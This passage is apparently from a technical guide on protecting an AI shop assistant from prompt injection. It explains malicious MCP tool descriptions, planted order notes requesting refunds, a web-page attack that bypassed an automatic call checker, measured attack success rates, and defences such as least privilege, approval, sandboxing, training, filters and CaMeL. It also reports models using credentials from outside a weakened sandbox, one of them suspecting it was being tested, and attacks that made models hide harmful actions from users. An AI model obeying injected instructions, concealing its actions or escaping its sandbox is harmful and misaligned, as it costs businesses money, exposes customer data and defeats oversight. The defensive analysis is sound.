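The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives outsiders another way to put text into the prompt. When the shop connects its parcel carrier's server, the host gives the model the carrier's descriptions of its tools along with those of get_order and issue_refund. A malicious server can use a description to influence how the model uses the shop's own tools, for example by including a false statement that a parcel lookup needs the customer's address and payment history. This can work even if the model never calls the tool with that description, because every description is in the prompt before the model makes any call.

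The person who approved the server may have seen only the tool's name, or an earlier, harmless description. The server can send different text whenever the host refreshes its list of tools. The shop can guard against this by storing the approved descriptions and disconnecting any tool whose description changes, though it must then review harmless updates too. It can also exclude outside servers from conversations that involve refunds. Under the specification, clients should trust a server's annotations about its tools only if they trust the server. This rule helps the host's developers, but a description in the prompt can still influence the model.

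Security engineers have long known a more general form of the problem, called the confused deputy. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to its own directory, which also held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. One of them named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, and it didn't check on whose behalf it was writing.

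The shop's assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because it can call issue_refund and the author of the note can't. An MCP server that uses one powerful account for all customers is another confused deputy. The usual remedy is to send the customer's own authorisation with each call, so that the server can check what that customer may do. This keeps one customer away from another's orders, but it doesn't help when the victim is allowed to take the action. For instance, people may forward their own email, so an email server would accept a forwarding call caused by a hidden instruction.

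### How often attacks succeed

Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. The organisers' paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reports about 272,000 attempted attacks by 464 participants against 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, participants could fill in one piece of outside text, such as an email or a product review. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer.

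Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. More capable models were only slightly more robust.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew which call to provoke. Real attackers usually know less. However, the count excludes successful attacks that weren't hidden, and attackers with more time or money might do better. It seems safer to treat the percentages as results for this level of effort than as an upper bound.

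An attacker also needs to succeed only once. If an attempt in scenario i succeeds with probability pᵢ, independently of earlier attempts, the average chance of at least one success in k attempts over N scenarios is

1 − (1/N) Σ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

This is the pass@k formula from the previous section on reliability, applied to the attacker's attempts instead of the model's. The next table compares measured results with the values this formula gives if every scenario is equally hard. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6, from a test where it operated a graphical interface, come from VentureBeat. The last three rows are from the Opus 5 system card, which used 1,130 attacks that had worked well across models in a later Gray Swan competition.

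| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If all scenarios were equally hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Practically 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The measured risk rises more slowly than the formula predicts for equally vulnerable scenarios, so the models probably resist almost every attempt in some scenarios and are easily defeated in others. For a shop, the average matters less than whether its own setup is vulnerable, which an attacker can find out by trying. Only the last three rows come from the same test, and even their conditions may have differed. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards, while the public service for GPT-5.6 Sol may have included some.

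The success of prompt injection depends as much on the setting as on the model, so a single score can be misleading. Anthropic also let an automated attacker adapt its attacks to the test scenarios over many attempts. In programming tasks, 0.56 percent of attempts against Opus 5 with reasoning succeeded, but with 200 attempts per scenario, 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. In a web browser, where human experts wrote the attacks, 3.7 percent of attempts succeeded. On the same browser test, 0.93 percent of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7 percent against Claude Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 had been slightly harder to attack than Sonnet 5 with the 1,130 fixed attacks (2.6 against 5.9 percent after 15 attempts).

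The most recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers models up to November 2026. iAfrica reports that attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts in 2.3 percent of cases, with Anthropic's models close behind. Two open-weight models were at the other end of the range, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 94.3 percent and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7 percent. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, but this evidently didn't give Nvidia's model a good score. A shop that runs an open model on its own computers to protect its customers' data may face a much larger risk of prompt injection.

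### Fewer permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its task requires. In the shop, get_order should therefore return only the logged-in customer's orders, and issue_refund should pay at most what the customer paid, once per order. These checks belong in the shop's functions, where no text in the prompt can change them. The note on order 4417 then can't cause a refund of 500 euros, but it could still cause an undeserved refund of 24 euros.

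Separate tools for reading and writing reduce the risk further. If a customer asks only about delivery, the runtime can offer get_order and withhold issue_refund until the customer asks for a refund. Until then, the model has no refund function to call in response to the note. But this protection is lost if the model itself decides when to add issue_refund and has already read the note.

Calls that only read data can also cause harm. Anthropic describes prompt injection as especially dangerous when a model can both access private data and take actions, since an attacker can then make it send the data out. Even a web search can do this, because the search terms leave the shop and could contain a customer's address. A support assistant that reads customer records should therefore have as few ways as possible to send text to outsiders.

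The main drawbacks of narrow permissions are that someone has to set up separate accounts and keep them up to date, and that the assistant can't handle as many customer requests. Narrow permissions are still the best place to start, because they limit the damage from errors, manipulation and overreach, and they work the same way with any model.

### Human approval

A person can stop a call that is within the model's permissions but wrong in the case at hand. This works well for rare, important calls, but people get used to approving frequent ones. If an employee checks 200 refunds a day and one in 2,000 is fraudulent, the employee will see a fraudulent one about once every ten working days, and by then may no longer be reading them carefully.

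If the shop requires approval only above 100 euros, an attacker can request 99. A weekly limit on each customer's total closes most of that gap. The approval screen should also show the call next to the order record and mark any value that came from a note or an email. A summary written by the model isn't enough, because the attacks in the competition succeeded partly by making the model leave things out of its final answer.

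Some developers now have software check calls instead of asking the user about each one. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has an auto mode that does this, and it has been the default since August 2026, according to Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested the mode on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of tries. It used a web page that contained no harmful instruction but made a step that ran his code look like a normal part of the task.

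In Anthropic's browser test of 129 scenarios, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 with auto mode on, while an attack succeeded against the older Opus 4.8 in one scenario. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample, zero out of 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent. Rehberger's result suggests that they aren't a fair sample, because an attacker looks for situations that the testers didn't think of. An automatic check is probably better than a person who approves everything, but it shouldn't be the only protection for a payment.

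### Isolated execution

When a model writes whole programs, the runtime can execute them in a sandbox without access to the network or to other files, as in the Cloudflare system described earlier. This isolation protects against bad code whatever its cause. It also makes the agent less useful, because a program without network access can't download a software library or look up an exchange rate. Developers therefore tend to allow exceptions, and bad code could use any of them to get out of the sandbox.

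Some models look for such ways out. Anthropic tested its recent models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened, and most of the tasks were impossible to solve from inside. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

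| Model | Went outside the sandbox |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a large improvement within one year, if it carries over to real use. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The tests were unusual because the model had to either escape the sandbox or fail the task. Real sandboxes should be stronger than this one, but real tasks are sometimes impossible too, and a model that reports the problem is safer than one that finds a way around it.

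Isolation does not protect against harmful calls that are supposed to leave the sandbox. A refund has to reach the payment system, so isolating the model's program cannot block a refund caused by a note without also blocking justified ones.

### Training and filters

Developers can also train models to ignore injected instructions, usually with reinforcement learning against an automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company trained through self-play and uses to find weaknesses before release. The large difference between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in Anthropic's tests suggests that developers can make models much more robust to these attacks within one generation.

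More attacks in the training data don't always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on an experiment by researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and Stockholm with the small model Qwen3-4B. They used two automated attackers to produce training data and then tried three unfamiliar attacks on the retrained models:

| Source of the training attacks | Working attacks found | Tasks hijacked by the worst new attack |
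| --- | --- | --- |
| PISmith | 7,132 | 19 of 40 |
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 of 40 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence, and the same happened in three of the four setups the researchers tried. They think the attackers kept rewording a few tricks, so the model learned to resist those and little else. Simple attacks had already worked on the original model in all 40 tasks, so these percentages are far higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

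The same researchers then rewarded the attacker for finding new kinds of attack and trained the model to check that each action served the user's request before taking it. After this training, ready-made attacks worked less than 0.5 percent of the time on AgentDojo, a widely used set of everyday agent tasks with injected instructions. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 weak tasks. The training didn't make the model less useful. Without an attack, it solved 65 percent of the tasks, up from 62 percent.

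A filter is a separate program that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. Anthropic's filters, which it calls probes, lowered the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 in programming tasks from 0.56 to 0.18 percent. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell from 13 to 4. But filters can also remove information the agent needs. PromptGuard, which discards any document it flags as suspicious, blocked slightly more attacks than the new training did in one test on Qwen3-4B, but the agent completed only 16 percent of its users' tasks because the discarded documents also contained necessary information. If the shop discarded the whole record of order 4417 because of its note, the assistant couldn't tell the customer where the parcel was.

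Training and filters make a harmful call less likely but do not rule it out, and neither the developer nor the shop can calculate how likely one remains when an attacker adapts. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before the model reads the note

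Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues took a different approach in 2025 with a system named CaMeL. It assumes that any text a model reads may mislead it, so the model that reads outside text is kept from choosing actions. A privileged model sees the user's request and the tool definitions, and writes a short program. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where every value came from, and checks a set of rules before each call.

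For the question about order 4417, the privileged model might write this program:

```python
order = get_order(order_id="4417")
answer = quarantined_model("When should this order arrive?", order)
show(answer)
```

The privileged model writes the program before anyone has fetched the record, so the note can't influence what the program does. When the program runs, the quarantined model reads the note and may well be fooled by it. But that model can only return text, and the program contains no call to issue_refund, so the shop doesn't pay a refund.

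It gets harder when the customer does want a refund, because the program must then contain the call:

```python
order = get_order(order_id="4417")
issue_refund(order_id="4417", amount=order["paid"])
```

The interpreter records the source of each value, so the shop could require that the order number come from the customer's own message and belong to that customer, and that the amount come from the payment field. Both conditions hold here, so the customer gets 24 euros. The request for 500 euros is in the note, a different field that the program never uses.

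Suppose instead that a marketplace seller decides how much to refund and writes the sum in a message. The program then has to ask the quarantined model to find the amount:

```python
message = get_seller_message(order_id="4417")
amount = quarantined_model("What refund does the seller offer?", message)
issue_refund(order_id="4417", amount=amount)
```

If the message has been tampered with, the quarantined model may return 500. The interpreter records that this number came from the seller's message, so the shop's rule can reject it or send it to an employee. The model doesn't need to recognise the attack. The rule also applies to an honest offer of 10 euros, so the employee has to check that too.

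On AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for the same kind of agent without protection. For a shop with 1,000 requests a day, that difference would give the staff 70 more requests to handle. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls the task performance comparable and reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents that work together, describes the loss in performance as modest and says CaMeL was much more secure than defences that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it. Microsoft has developed a related system, FIDES, which also controls where information may flow, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

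CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how persuasive an attack is. If a program contains no refund call, it can't issue a refund, even on the attacker's 250th attempt. This is a better argument for CaMeL than its low attack success rate on AgentDojo, since ordinary training now achieves a low rate too.

CaMeL protects only against what its rules cover. The quarantined model can still give the customer a false delivery date or promise a refund that nobody has approved. If a customer falsely claims that the mug arrived broken, CaMeL will carry out the request as long as the rules permit it, because the claim came through the trusted channel. If the program contains a condition such as "refund if the note says the parcel was damaged", whoever wrote the note decides whether the shop pays, unless the interpreter also traces the source of the data that the condition depends on.

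Some requests don't fit the design. An employee might ask the assistant to read a supplier's email and do what the supplier asks. The privileged model can't plan those actions without reading the untrusted text that describes them. The assistant would have to refuse or ask the employee to approve each step, which brings back approval fatigue.

CaMeL depends on the privileged model's ability to write a correct program from tool definitions alone, a skill that training on code plausibly improves. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL will cause fewer tasks to fail as models get better at coding and planning. The shop will still have to write the rules, because nothing in a model's training data determines who can get a refund for a broken mug.
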